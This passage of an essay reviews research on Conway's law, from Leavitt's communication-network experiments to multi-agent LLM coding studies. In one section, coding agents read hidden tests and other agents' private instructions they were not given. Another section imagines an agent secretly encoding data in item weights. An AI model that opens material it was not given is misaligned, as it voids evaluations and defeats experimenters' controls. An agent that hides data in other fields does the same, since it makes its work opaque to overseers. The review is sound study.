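The temporary groups are only a partial exception, since their members often communicated heavily while the work lasted. Developers on the GNU project, for example, collaborated over mailing lists and instant messages. But in some programming contests, competitors built on each other's work without cooperating, because they could read and reuse each other's entries. According to a study by Gulley that Colfer and Baldwin cite, the winning program was the "tangled effort of dozens of people".

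This is possible because contributors can get the information they need from the work itself. A contributor looks at the current state of the program, submits a change and sees what happens, and the next person continues from the result. Researchers call this stigmergy, a word they also use for how social insects coordinate through the traces they leave in their surroundings.

This is practical when contributors can see and understand the work, change it easily, and test the change quickly. Good tools also let them undo a change that does damage. Software meets these conditions unusually well, whereas you can't undo a cut in a sheet of metal. Simulations and 3-D printing bring physical products somewhat closer to meeting them.

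Conway's argument assumes that each part has one designer or group of designers, so it doesn't cover teams that can edit each other's parts. If the shop's delivery team alone controls the table of shipping rates, the checkout team must ask it for rates by weight. If anyone can edit the table, someone from checkout can add the weights without negotiating an interface with the delivery team, run the tests, and restore the old table if the parcels page breaks.

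Stigmergy works only if each person can choose what to do without first finding out what the others are about to do, and the evidence for it comes mostly from small contributions. Larger or more interdependent components usually fall to a small group of core developers, who work across the whole program and talk to each other often. So open projects appear to do without direct communication mainly when a change is unlikely to affect much else.

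#### Modular code without matching teams

The open-source programs in the matched-pair study were more modular than the companies' programs, which seems odd if open projects don't mirror. Four studies in Colfer and Baldwin's sample found open-source code more modular or easier to understand, while three others found no strict division of the code into modules, or no match between modules and groups of people.

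Both findings can be right, because a program can have a low propagation cost without being divided into many separate modules. Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak examined a large sample of programs in 2014 and found that most had a single central core of interdependent files, surrounded by simpler ones. Open-source programs had consistently smaller cores than comparable company programs.

The size of the core strongly affects propagation cost because every file in the core can affect every other. In a program of 1,000 files, a core of 200 fills 200 × 200 = 40,000 of the million cells in the visibility matrix, which adds 4 percentage points to the propagation cost. A core of 600 adds 36. Neither program necessarily has teams that correspond to its modules. In the program with the smaller core, a volunteer from any group can safely change a file outside the core without consulting anyone.

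A weaker form of mirroring might still hold, with core developers working mainly on the core files. Colfer and Baldwin thought this plausible, but as of 2016 nobody had tested it.

### Reviews and studies since

Sorkun and Andrea Furlan reviewed 83 papers published from 1996 onward and found that 26 (31%) supported the mirroring hypothesis and 57 (69%) were critical of it. This looks like the reverse of Colfer and Baldwin's result, but the two reviews counted different things. Sorkun and Furlan considered only whether modular products lead to modular organizations, so they left out Conway's direction, from organization to product. They also counted a paper as critical if it cast any doubt on the hypothesis, for instance by arguing that close ties with suppliers are worthwhile even when the product is modular. Researchers could publish many such papers even if firms mirrored most of the time.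 Leaving out the 18 purely conceptual papers hardly changes the result, with 19 of the remaining 65 in support.

Sorkun and Furlan found no statistically significant differences between the critical and supportive papers in the industries they studied or the measures they used, and ruled out research design as an explanation for the disagreement. That conclusion is premature, because car studies made up 46% of the critical papers and 31% of the supportive ones, and with only 26 papers in the smaller group, a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach significance.

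They concluded that mirroring depends on circumstances, and identified six that weaken it:

- the technologies in the components change quickly or differ widely;
- the design of the product is new;
- the design is complex;
- the necessary skills are scattered among suppliers;
- rivalry is strong among the leading firms or among their suppliers;
- logistics costs are high.

The first three fit the idea that mirroring fails when firms don't know all the dependencies. The last has little to do with communication. A supplier might set up next to a car plant to save on transport, and a study that counts location as a tie would record a close relationship even if the two firms had little to discuss. Fewer than half of the organizational measures in these papers (47 of 108) concerned coordination, such as exchanging information or developing products jointly.

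Later work has examined how mirroring changes over time. Burton, Sarpong and O'Regan, in *Architectural correspondence, architectural misting and innovation*, describe research by Burton and Galvin on UK financial services from the mid-1980s to 2014. That research found that firms alternated between mirroring their products and not mirroring them, mainly because of new technology and changes in regulation. The paper also cites a study of air conditioning in which buyers and suppliers communicated more when a component's technology was changing, however modular the component was. Whether a study finds mirroring in an industry might therefore depend on the period it covers.

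Most explanations for weak mirroring concern technology or suppliers. In *Breaking Mirror for the Customers*, Leo (2022) asked whether customers matter too. To hold the product's design nearly constant, the study covered 177 businesses that build complete computers on Intel's x86 standard. Ready-made parts for these machines are widely available, so the mirroring hypothesis predicts that the businesses will just buy parts and assemble them. But about half developed or modified at least one component themselves, or worked with software makers to tune a program to their machines.

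Three raters used catalogs and marketing materials to score, on a ten-point scale, how much performance and reliability each business's customers needed. Each extra point for performance multiplied the odds of departing from ready-made parts by about 1.4, and each extra point for reliability by about 1.9, after controlling for business size, military certification and whether the business also sold components. Leo argues that customers who need more speed can often wait for faster chips, but a system doesn't become reliable just because its parts improve. Failures tend to come from interactions that nobody foresaw when writing the standard, and finding them takes people who know how several components work inside.

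This fits the history of the Pratt & Whitney engine, where the serious failures came from interfaces that the teams had underestimated. The study's measure is indirect, though. It records whether a business changed any component, even if it only rewrote one driver (a small program that controls a piece of hardware), and not who talked to whom. Leo also notes another possible reason for the result on reliability. Customers with critical systems often want spare parts for much longer than ordinary suppliers provide them, and a business might make its own components just to guarantee the supply.

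## What happens when a communication structure is imposed on people

In nearly all the studies so far, firms chose their own structures, so a match between communication and product could have come about in any of three ways that Colfer and Baldwin distinguish. Conway thought the organization shapes the product. If the online shop's checkout and delivery teams never talk, the basket won't look up shipping rates. Thompson thought the work shapes the organization. Because the basket depends on the price table, a sensible owner puts the checkout and catalogue teams in one office. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, who studied the computer industry, argued in 2000 that each shapes the other. A simple interface for parcels might let the owner hand delivery to an outside firm. Once that firm has its own staff and other customers, redesigning the basket and the shipping rates together becomes hard.

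A match between organization and product could appear without any firm changing. Colfer and Baldwin point out that competitive markets reward the combinations of product and organization that deliver the most value at the least cost. If mismatched firms go out of business, researchers who study the industry later will find mostly matched ones.

Whether an organization's structure shapes its products or the reverse matters to anyone who wants to change one in order to affect the other. *Conway's Law, the Mirroring Hypothesis, and the Importance of Technological Considerations* applies Thompson's view to antitrust law. It argues that a firm's structure must reflect the technology of its products, so officials shouldn't break up a digital platform without considering which of its tasks depend on one another. On Conway's view, the separated firms would in time design products that divide along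 the new boundary. A correlation between structure and product is compatible with both views. Cases where somebody imposed a structure from outside provide better evidence.

### Five students at a partitioned table

The classic experiments come from Alex Bavelas's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Leavitt (1949), *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, reported the best-known one, which became a journal article in 1951. He seated five students around a table with partitions between them and let them communicate only by passing written cards through slots. Each student had a list of five symbols out of a possible six, and the group had to find the only symbol on all five lists. Each student also had six switches, one for each symbol, and a problem ended when all five students had thrown a switch.

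By blocking some of the slots, Leavitt could impose any network he liked. He chose four:

- In the circle, each student could write to two neighbors.
- The chain was a circle with one link missing, so the two students at the ends had only one contact each.
- In the Y, one student had three contacts, and the fifth student could reach only one of those three.
- In the wheel, four students could write only to the fifth, at the hub.

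A hundred undergraduates took part, in 20 groups, with five groups to each network. Every group solved 15 problems in about 50 minutes.

Leavitt worked out beforehand the fewest messages and the least time each network needed. Any group of five needs at least eight messages, four to collect the information in one place and four to send out the answer. If each student writes one card at a time, the circle is fastest, finishing in as few as three rounds of messages, although that takes 14 messages. A wheel needs five rounds, one for the others to send in their symbols and four for the hub to answer them one by one.

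The circle did not turn out to be faster:

| Average per group, unless stated | Circle | Chain | Y | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest correct solution | 50 s | 53 s | 35 s | 32 s |
| Fewest messages in a correct solution | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Errors in all 15 problems | 16.6 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Errors in the last 8 problems | 7.6 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Members' enjoyment of their job (0–100) | 66 | 62 | 58 | 47 |
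| Members (of 25) naming the most-named position as leader | 6 | 12 | 17 | 23 |

One wheel group accounts for much of the wheel's error total, because the student at its hub at first mistook incoming symbols for answers.

The difference came from how the groups organized themselves. By the fourth or fifth problem, the wheel groups had settled into a routine: the hub collected the symbols and sent out the answer. The circle groups never found a routine, and their members mostly reported sending messages until they received an answer or could work one out. They could have ignored one of their five links and worked as a chain, but every circle group used all of them on every problem. The network limited what a group could do, but the members still had to agree on a method, and an obvious center made this easier.

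Members also tended to see the person at the center as the leader. In the wheel, 23 of the 25 members named a leader, and all 23 named the hub. In the circle, only about half named anyone, and their choices were scattered. Hubs rated their enjoyment at 97 out of 100 on average, while the other four positions averaged between 20 and 43. On average, circle members enjoyed their own jobs the most but thought the least of their groups. Leavitt attributed these differences to independence, since a student at the edge of a network can do little except wait for someone else's answer.

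The wheel was efficient, but it may have discouraged new methods. Some students realized they could save time by writing down only the symbol they lacked, instead of the five they had. The idea came up in two circle groups, and all five members adopted it both times. It came up in four wheel groups, but only one adopted it fully, and one wheel member who suggested it was ordered not to use it. These numbers are too small to show that centralized groups resist new methods, but they would be a good reason to test whether they do.

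Leavitt also did not think he had really tested speed, because times varied so much and groups spent so much of each problem writing and passing cards. He found significant differences in speed only when he compared each group's fastest solution. His results on messages and leadership are much clearer.

### Whether the effects last

In *Some Effects of Prolonged Experience in Communication Nets*, Shaw and Rothschild (1956) kept groups in the same network for several days to see whether they would overcome a bad network with practice. When everyone could communicate with everyone, most groups exchanged information that way. Groups with a single center organized themselves around it. Groups in which each person could reach several others, but not all, appeared completely disorganized. A partly connected network may therefore be worse than either extreme, because it has no obvious center and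 doesn't let everyone find out what is going on.

*Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) reviews this research and describes some early evidence that the best network depended on how difficult the problem was. Mulder later found that centralized groups did better on both simple and difficult problems once they had developed a centralized way of making decisions.

Guetzkow and Simon, in *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance* (1955), called Leavitt's kind of task a prototype of what happens in government and business, where people assemble information, make a decision and issue orders. It is not a prototype of design, though, because the right answer was a single symbol however people passed the cards. Such an experiment can show that a network affects how people work, but not that it affects the structure of what they make.

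### Sixteen people and an invented terrorist plot

Most work requires people to interpret facts as well as find them, and Shore and colleagues studied the two separately. They asked groups of 16 people to work out who would carry out a terrorist attack, on what target, in which country and when. During 25 minutes at a computer, each person could search a pool of 69 to 83 clues once a minute, send clues to their contacts in the network, and look at the answers those contacts had entered. Each person earned 15 cents a minute for every part they currently had right, but nobody knew during the session which answers were right.

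The results cover 51 sessions with 352 people, who could take part up to three times. For each session, the researchers picked one of four networks at random and assigned people to random places in it. The networks differed in clustering, the share of a person's contacts who are also in contact with each other. The "caveman" network had four groups of four, with everyone in a group connected to each other and a few links between groups. The hierarchy had similar groups arranged around a center. The third was the caveman network with some links moved to create shortcuts between groups, and the fourth was a ring like Leavitt's circle.

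| Network | Sessions | Contacts per person | Clustering | Times searchers found each clue | Different answers entered | Group's pay per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caveman | 17 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 4.0 | 35 | $3.92 |
| Hierarchy | 11 | 3.4 | 0.73 | 4.1 | 36 | $3.66 |
| Rewired caveman | 14 | 3.6 | 0.30 | 4.2 | 41 | $3.56 |
| Ring | 9 | 2.0 | 0 | 4.8 | 41 | $3.26 |

The last three columns are the model's estimates for a group's first session with one of the three sets of clues.

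The fairest comparison is between the caveman network and its rewired version, because people in the ring also had fewer contacts. The caveman network had about the same number of links as the rewired one but more clustering. Its groups did less duplicate searching, entered about 15% fewer different answers and earned about 10% more, and all three differences were statistically significant. Shore and colleagues' explanation is that if your contacts all share their clues with each other, you can see what they have already found and look for something else. You can also see what they have concluded, and you may copy it.

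The caveman groups' advantage in searching was mainly that they found the same clues again less often. Dividing the estimated number of finds by the average number of times searchers found each clue gives about 67 different clues for the caveman groups and 66 for the ring groups, but the ring groups needed about 17% more finds. With a bigger pool of clues, the clustered caveman groups might have learned more.

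Clustering also didn't fully explain success. The hierarchy was the most clustered of the four networks, but its earnings were not significantly different from those of the rewired network. The lower number of different answers did no visible harm in this task, although it might in one where the first plausible answer is usually wrong. People in clustered positions who copied an answer were more likely to copy an incorrect one. Shore and colleagues treat this as a correlation, because they randomized whole networks and a person's results also depend on the rest of the network.

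These results seem to contradict Leavitt's, since his wheel had no clustering and did well. Shore and colleagues think the rules probably explain the difference. Leavitt's students wrote to one person at a time, so extra channels mostly added uncertainty about where to send messages. In the later experiment, people could share a clue with several contacts at once, and channels between those contacts helped everyone keep track. If so, a manager can't choose a good network without knowing how people will use it, and limiting people to private one-to-one messages may undo the benefit of a well-connected team.

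Shore and colleagues suggest sharing facts and interpretations through different networks. People would share raw information widely within their clusters but keep their theories to themselves until a variety had developed. This is more precise than cutting or adding channels, but their experiment did not test it.

### Arranging teams to get an architecture

Software firms have tried to impose structures on a larger scale with the "inverse Conway maneuver", which means choosing an architecture first and then arranging the teams to match. On a podcast by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, the host Birgitta Böckeler credited the idea to her colleagues Jonny LeRoy and Matt Simons, who wrote about it in 2010. Their article was probably *Contending with Creaky Platforms CIO* (Simons, 2010), which is about companies struggling with old software.

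The idea spread with microservices, the practice of building a program from small services that different teams can run and change independently. Thoughtworks' *Inverse Conway Maneuver* (2015), an entry in the consultancy's guide to new techniques, rated it "Trial". The entry adds that a firm's technology and business architectures should ideally have the same structure, which goes further than Conway's argument about interfaces.

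On the podcast, James Lewis, a Thoughtworks consultant, gave an example of the problem the maneuver is meant to fix. A client had one team for web pages, another for the services behind them and a third for the database. Adding a single field to a web form required a change from each team and a project manager to coordinate them, and took three to six months. Martin Fowler, another Thoughtworks consultant, recommended small teams that each include every skill needed to serve one kind of customer request.

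This advice is closer to Thompson's than the name suggests. Thompson wanted to fit the organization to its work, and the maneuver fits it to work that doesn't exist yet. Putting the web and database people on one team opens a channel between people whose parts depend on each other, and the research on congruence gives some reason to expect this to help. The maneuver also closes channels by separating the new teams from each other, on the theory that the architecture will divide in the same places.

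Nearly all the evidence for the inverse Conway maneuver is testimony from practitioners. Consultants who sell reorganizations are not neutral judges of them, and their clients usually got new code, new tools and more attention from management at the same time as the reorganization. Fowler's most memorable story is about an architect giving in to Conway's law, not about the maneuver. A friend of his became the architect of a program with six teams in six cities and immediately decided that it would have six major subsystems, though he had no idea what they would be.

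In *Conway's Law Doesn't Apply to Rigid Designs*, Mathias Verraes accepts that systems mimic organizations but argues that a reorganization can't fix a broken design. His example of a system that matches its organization is GitHub, whose dispersed staff built a tool for dispersed collaboration and used the tool itself to build it. GitHub didn't achieve that match by rearranging its teams.

Suppose the code for the online shop's basket and payment form has become badly tangled, and the owner splits the checkout team in two. The code is still tangled, and the people who need to untangle it are now on different teams. The maneuver seems most likely to work on new code. With old code, it might at least motivate the teams to separate their parts, but somebody still has to do that work. Böckeler described the process as a cycle in which teams, architecture and product keep adjusting to each other.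 That may be sound practice, but if all three change together, nobody can tell how much the team structure contributed.

### Close-knit teams that made modular products

Managers can also change an architecture directly and leave the organization mostly unchanged. The best-documented case is the redesign of the Mozilla browser. In *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, MacCormack and colleagues compared Linux with the first version of Mozilla, which Netscape had developed as a commercial product, and found Linux significantly more modular, as the mirroring hypothesis predicts. Developers then redesigned Mozilla to make it more modular, and the new version was significantly more modular than both the old one and Linux. MacCormack and colleagues concluded that "purposeful managerial actions" can have a large effect on a design's structure.

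They also wrote that when a company releases its code to the public, the move is likely to fail unless the program has an "architecture for participation", one that outsiders can contribute to. A firm that redesigns its program for this reason is designing it for an organization that it hopes to have but that doesn't exist yet. None of the three causal readings describes this very well, because the future organization influences the product through what the designers expect and want.

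Black & Decker's shared power-tool components, one of the exceptions in Colfer and Baldwin's review, are a similar case in a physical product. Designers of a shared part have to find out what every tool needs from it, so the company probably needed more communication to create the modular design than it needed afterwards.

In both cases, people who could talk freely made products whose parts depended on each other less, so a manager who wants a modular product doesn't have to stop people from talking.

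Each of these cases follows a single company before and after a change, with no comparison group. A second version may be more modular just because its designers learned from the first, as Brooks would have expected.

### What a restriction demonstrably does

The laboratory experiments show that restricting who can communicate with whom affects how many messages people send, how often they duplicate each other's searches, how many different answers they consider, and how well they do. Leavitt's results make it very likely that it also affects who leads and who enjoys the work. Whether a restriction helps depends on the task and on the shape of the remaining network. The wheel was the most restrictive of Leavitt's networks for four of its five members, yet its groups solved the problem with the fewest messages.

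These effects come from short sessions among people who had little reason to get around the rules. In Shore and colleagues' experiment, strangers with pseudonyms could share a clue with a few clicks, and when they shared, they used 93% of their available links on average. Employees know one another and can talk outside an imposed network, and the researchers acknowledge that managers can rarely impose a network as they did. A restriction will probably have a weaker effect in a real firm than in the laboratory, or a different one.

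None of these experiments had people make something with parts, so the effect of an imposed communication structure on a product's structure remains an inference. It is a reasonable one, supported by Conway's argument and by the history of GCA, whose departments made it hard to see how the parts of a new stepper fitted together. To test it directly, researchers could ask 40 teams to build the same small online shop, forbid the checkout and delivery people to communicate in 20 randomly chosen teams, and count the links between the finished parts. They would also need to check whether the shops charged the right shipping fee.

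There is even less evidence on whether a restriction changes the aims a product serves. Leavitt gave all his students the same aim. Shore and colleagues paid people individually and left out competition and group rewards to study the network alone. Their clustered groups did converge on fewer answers, but those were beliefs about who would attack what, and everyone still wanted to be right. To find out whether cutting a channel can split a group's goal, researchers would have to give people goals that could conflict, such as quick sales and cheap postage, and see which the group's combined work favored. Such experiments are slow and expensive with people but far easier with AI agents, whose channels an experimenter can open and close almost as completely as Leavitt did with his slots.

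## Whether the work of AI agents mirrors their communication

People use "Conway's law" for two different claims about AI agents. One is that a firm's agents will divide up work as its departments do, because people in each department design their own agents. The other treats the agents as the designers, and holds that when several of them write a program, its structure will copy the communication channels among them. A firm could confirm the first claim even if its agents never exchanged a message, so evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other.

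### Agents that follow the organization chart

The first claim applies the ordinary law to a new kind of product, and it rests largely on commentary. *Conway's Law for AI Systems* (tianpan.co, 2026) gives the example of an online retailer whose search, recommendations, checkout and fulfillment teams each build an agent for their own area, so the agents inherit every bottleneck between the teams. *Conway's Law Comes for Your Agent Fleet* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes a billing agent whose responsibilities end exactly where the finance department stops talking to the product department. The advisory firm Forrester, in its commentary *Conway's Law*, expects AI systems to reproduce a firm's flaws "at machine speed".

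A firm's agents could plausibly mirror its communication, since people still decide which agents to build. But a billing agent needs permission to read billing data, which the finance department usually controls, so access rules could set the agent's boundary even in a firm where finance and product talk often. To test the claim, a researcher would have to map the agents and the conversations in a sample of firms and count how often they match. MetaGPT and ChatDev, whose agents have software company job titles, don't count as evidence because their designers deliberately copied the structure of such a company.

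### Conway's premises, applied to agents

The second claim depends on whether Conway's argument holds when the designers are agents. The argument applies only if some designers have no channel between them, which is almost always true of a large group of people because nobody has time to talk to everyone.

Agents can communicate without a separate conversation between every pair. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded the messages in groups of up to 16 coding agents, any of which could write to any other. On a task with 16 steps, groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents sent about 21, 47 and 47 messages on average, although the number of possible pairs rose from 6 to 28 to 120. The largest groups increasingly wrote to everyone at once, and 12 of the 20 groups of 16 sent only broadcasts.

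Reading is the larger burden. In groups of eight on another task, the agents re-read about 10.5 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of earlier text in each run. So the number of conversations limits agents less than it limits people, but an engineer may still want to close some channels to reduce the amount of text agents process.

The premise that designers must talk to connect their parts is also weaker for agents, which often work in one shared folder and can read each other's files. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) varied only the network among 4 to 100 agents. It let agents communicate only with their direct neighbors, because a record that all of them could read would have made "every structure equally dense". Only the network that connected every agent to every other reached consensus consistently. Copies of one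 model have learned from the same text, so they probably make the same unstated choices more often than two people would, and their parts may fit together without discussion.

### Human limits and model limits

Language models have limits of their own, and they differ from ours:

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What they can consider at once | about seven items, in George Miller's 1956 estimate | any text that fits in the context window, which can be millions of tokens |
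| What they keep afterwards | years of knowledge about past decisions | nothing from earlier sessions, unless a file or other store outside the model holds it |
| What a conversation costs | the time of everyone in it | text that each agent may have to process again at every step |

The first row exaggerates the difference, since one of a person's seven items can be a whole subsystem that they know well.

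Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap*, conclude from this contrast that human divisions of labor suit language models badly. They argue that programmers hide the inside of each module mainly because people can keep so little in mind. People can cope with what is hidden because they remember things like why a colleague took an odd shortcut last year. A model could take in the whole program but has no such memory, so hiding part of the program leaves it to guess at information it could have used.

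They illustrate this with an imagined agent managing perishable food that needs each item's expiry date, which the interface doesn't show. The agent encodes the date in the last decimals of the item's weight, so that 1.25 kg becomes 1.250001719842 kg. This works until another agent, which has no record of the trick, rounds the weight and erases the date.

Wang and colleagues also object to giving agents job titles. A "developer" agent must describe its solution in English, and a "tester" agent must then reconstruct the solution from that description. If a "manager" agent invents an unrequested feature, the others build and approve it because they have no memory of the project that would lead them to object.

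They would let agents see the whole program and coordinate through signals left in it, which is a form of stigmergy. Each part n would carry a score for how risky it is to change:

V(n) = α × (how many other parts depend on n) + β × (how often n's state has changed),

where α and β are weights that engineers choose. Agents would prefer to make changes where V is low. Temporary fixes would carry a mark that fades once the underlying problem has gone, so that a later agent knows it can remove them.

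Wang and colleagues report no experiment, and the failures they describe are hypothetical. They concede that modules help to control dependencies, verify parts and change them independently, that job titles help people hold someone accountable, and that soft signals are not enough for medical devices or aviation. They also expect people to have trouble reading the resulting programs.

The first of these concessions seems to me the most damaging. Parnas argued for information hiding largely on the basis of how many modules programmers would have to rewrite after a change, and that number is the same whether people or agents do the rewriting. The score V also steers agents away from parts that many others depend on, which is much of what a module boundary does. Wang and colleagues cite research on "context rot", in which a model's results get worse as its input grows, so there may be good reasons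 to show a model only part of the program.

### Two agents, one class and no conversation

Experiments on coding agents give some support to both sides. In *The Specification Gap*, Camilo Chacón Sartori had two agents write parts of the same class without communicating. A class combines stored data, such as a set of job vacancies, with the functions that work on it, such as those for publishing the vacancies. The experiment used 51 classes from ClassEval, a published set of programming exercises.

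Two agents wrote alternate functions of a class, and a program combined their code. Neither agent could see the constructor, the code that creates the shared data, so each had to work out from the specification how to store the data. To make disagreement likely, Chacón Sartori told one agent always to use lists and the other always to use dictionaries, which store each item under a key. For comparison, a single agent with no such instruction wrote the whole class and could see the constructor.

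He repeated this with four specifications, each less detailed than the last. The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, and he ran a replication three times with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows the average share of tests that the code passed:

| Specification | One agent (Sonnet) | Two agents (Sonnet) | One agent (Haiku) | Two agents (Haiku) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
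| Full descriptions with worked examples | 88.6% | 58.2% | 86.6% | 61.1% |
| The same without the examples | 77.8% | 43.0% | 75.5% | 36.7% |
| Simplified, without naming data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% | 66.8% | 31.8% |
| Only the functions' names and inputs | 55.8% | 24.6% | 55.2% | 25.4% |

Two agents that never exchanged a message passed well over half the tests when the specification was complete, which is further evidence against Conway's premise that designers must negotiate to connect their parts. But they scored about 25 to 39 percentage points below a single agent, however good the specification. The paper stresses the loss of named data structures, but the two agents' scores fell most when the worked examples were removed, by 15 points with Sonnet and 24 with Haiku. Examples may substitute so well for negotiation because they show exactly what goes in and what comes out.

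Part of the gap comes from the hidden constructor. In a further experiment on 50 classes, Chacón Sartori showed or hid the constructor for both arrangements:

| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.3% | 61.1% |
| Two agents | 56.6% | 41.2% |

Hiding the constructor led to a loss of 11 to 15 points, and dividing the work led to a loss of 16 to 20. He concludes that the second loss comes from writing code independently and not from the instructions about lists and dictionaries. That doesn't follow, because the agents had opposite instructions even when both could see the constructor. Two agents without such instructions might have agreed much more often.

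Chacón Sartori also tried to repair the damage by asking a third agent to merge two halves written from the barest specification. When this agent had the full specification, the merged code passed 88.9% of the tests. When it had only the barest one, the code passed 52.7%, whether or not the agent also received an automatic report of the conflicts between the halves. He concludes that the specification is what allows recovery. But a single agent working alone from each specification scored about the same, so the merging agent may simply have rewritten the class.

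His conflict detector was a better diagnosis than cure. Of the 30 classes that it flagged at the barest level, 29 did fail.

The agents couldn't talk to each other, so the study can't show how much conversation would have helped. The division of work was also close to the worst possible, since alternating the functions split a module that Parnas would have given to one person. For work this interdependent, the results support Wang and colleagues' view that a model does better when it has access to everything.

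### Dividing the work along its dependencies

A better division gave a different result. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, describe Co-Coder, a system that splits a programming project among agents according to the dependencies between its files. Before any agent writes code, a language model drafts a list of the files, what each defines and which others it needs. Co-Coder then looks for the division with the lowest value of

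T = W + α × C,

where W is the time taken by the longest chain of work that has to happen in sequence, C is the cost of passing information between agents whose files depend on each other, and α sets how much C counts.

Suppose that in the online shop the price table takes 5 minutes to write, and the basket and the search box take 10 minutes each. Both depend on the price table but not on each other. One agent needs 25 minutes to write all three. If a second agent writes the search box, W falls to 15 minutes, so dividing the work saves time as long as telling that agent about the price table takes less than 10 minutes. If the search box also depended on the basket, a second agent would save no time, because it could not start the search box until the basket was finished.

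Co-Coder first sets aside the files that nearly everything depends on and groups the rest so that strongly connected files go to one agent. It then splits off any files in a group that could be worked on in parallel. Each agent starts on a file once the files it depends on are complete.

Yang and colleagues compared this with three other arrangements on 28 Python projects, using OpenAI's gpt-5-mini throughout. The time and cost figures are for the 18 larger projects, relative to a single agent:

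| Arrangement | Tests passed, 10 small projects | Tests passed, 18 larger projects | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, working through the files in sequence | 56.8% | 20.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One agent per file | 57.7% | 23.3% | 0.64 | 1.60 |
| Claude Code's agent teams, which divide the work themselves | 54.1% | 16.3% | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Co-Coder | 68.1% | 34.1% | 0.48 | 0.65 |

The gains over a single agent were larger on projects with more dependencies per file (a correlation of 0.65 across 16 projects). On the hardest project, the web framework Flask, no arrangement passed any of the 482 tests.

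This result is evidence against Wang and colleagues' claim. The single agent could see the whole project, and the larger projects averaged only about 2,400 lines in their original versions, yet it did worse than agents that each concentrated on a part. The result also resembles the finding that work goes better when communication matches dependencies, except that here the engineers changed which agent did what and kept the communication channels the same. However, Co-Coder differs from the other arrangements in both how it divides the work and the order in which agents do it, so this comparison can't show which matters more.

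### What agents do when they can talk

Destefanis and Aste's records mostly show the work shaping communication, the reverse of what Conway expected. They gave groups of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents one of two kinds of task. In one, each agent held a fragment of the specification for a single function, so the group had to combine the fragments. In the other, the agents wrote successive steps of a chain, each using the output of the step before.

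In groups of four with the shared specification, the average agent exchanged repeated messages with 2.9 of its 3 colleagues. In the chain, the average was 1.6, close to the 1.5 we would expect if each agent had talked only to its neighbors. Nobody had told the agents whom to write to, so this is mirroring in the direction that Thompson described.

Agents can communicate and still fail to agree on an interface, as happened in one chain of eight steps for calculating invoices. Groups of two or four agents succeeded in nine runs out of ten. With eight agents, each responsible for one step, all ten runs failed at the same place. The specification told the agent calculating tax to pass on unrounded figures and the next agent to round once at the end, so each had only half of the rounding convention. In smaller groups, one agent had both halves. The eight-agent groups discussed rounding in every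 run but didn't settle it.

Naming a coordinator made little difference. When Destefanis and Aste told one agent that it was the coordinator, messages didn't concentrate on it. In a later set of runs, groups with a coordinator succeeded 69 times out of 93, and groups without one succeeded 69 times out of 91. This supports Conway's distinction between the communication structure and the organization chart, since naming a coordinator changed only the chart.

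The later runs were necessary because the agents had found information they hadn't been given. In the original experiment, they opened the hidden tests in 234 runs and another agent's private instructions in 129. Destefanis and Aste then replaced these files with dummies, and agents still opened the dummy instructions in 66% of runs. An experimenter who restricts messages between agents therefore can't assume that they have no other way to get information.

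### Comparing team structures

Other experiments compare ready-made ways of organizing agents. *Evaluating Classical Software Process Models as Coordination Mechanisms for LLM-Based Software Generation* (Ha, Kien and colleagues, 2025) compares three processes that human developers use. Waterfall goes through the phases once in order, the V-Model pairs each phase with a matching kind of testing, and Agile repeats short cycles of design, coding and testing. The researchers used MetaGPT to build 11 small programs, such as a snake game and an expense tracker, with each process and each of four language models, for a total of 132 runs.

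| Median per program | Waterfall | V-Model | Agile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 13 | 19 | 37 |
| Lines of code | 475 | 934 | 578 |
| Manual tests failed | 100% | 90% | 40% |

The process had a very large effect on the number of files, and Ha and colleagues detected no effect from the choice of language model. The number of files reflects product structure more closely than a test score does. But the parts of a program with many files can still depend heavily on one another, and the Agile agents kept snapshots of the code from each cycle, which may have raised the count. All three processes also had similar central coordination, so the study compared sequences of work more than communication structures. Ha and colleagues treat the difference in test failures as tentative.

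Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025), in *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, varied who could communicate with whom. In flat teams, three to seven agents read each other's answers over several rounds and then voted. In hierarchical teams, a leader gave instructions, collected the answers and decided. Across four question-answering and classification tasks, the flat teams were about five points more accurate on average, and their advantage was statistically significant on two of the tasks. The two kinds of team also differed in how they made decisions, so communication alone may not explain the advantage. The four models were small. The answers, like the symbols in Leavitt's experiment, had no internal structure to measure.

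The comparison closest to Conway's question is in *LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement* (Kanamarlapudi and K, 2026). It compares 12 arrangements in which agents drafted, reviewed, debated or merged designs for programs such as a billing system. Three AI models scored the design documents from 1 to 5 on 12 qualities, one of which was module structure and the direction of dependencies.

In three of the arrangements, agents produced three designs independently and another agent merged them. These arrangements had the lowest overall scores, 3.7 to 4.3, compared with 4.5 for a single agent, and their module structure scored 0.10 to 0.23 points lower. The designers' lack of communication could explain the lower scores, but so could compression, because the merging agent had to reduce about 25,000 tokens of input to roughly 5,000. The scores are also judgments about documents, and nobody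 counted dependencies in a finished program.

### The missing experiment

Most of these studies measured how well the agents did, and few measured the structure of what they made:

| Study | What differed between groups | What it measured | Product structure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Specification Gap* | detail of the shared specification | tests passed | no |
| Yang and colleagues | division and order of the work | tests passed, time, cost | no |
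| Destefanis and Aste | group size, use of shared files, a named coordinator | tests passed, messages, tokens | no |
| Ha and colleagues | development process | size, cost, code quality, test failures | only the number of files and lines |
| Muralidharan and colleagues | flat or hierarchical teams, agents' assigned identities | accuracy | no |
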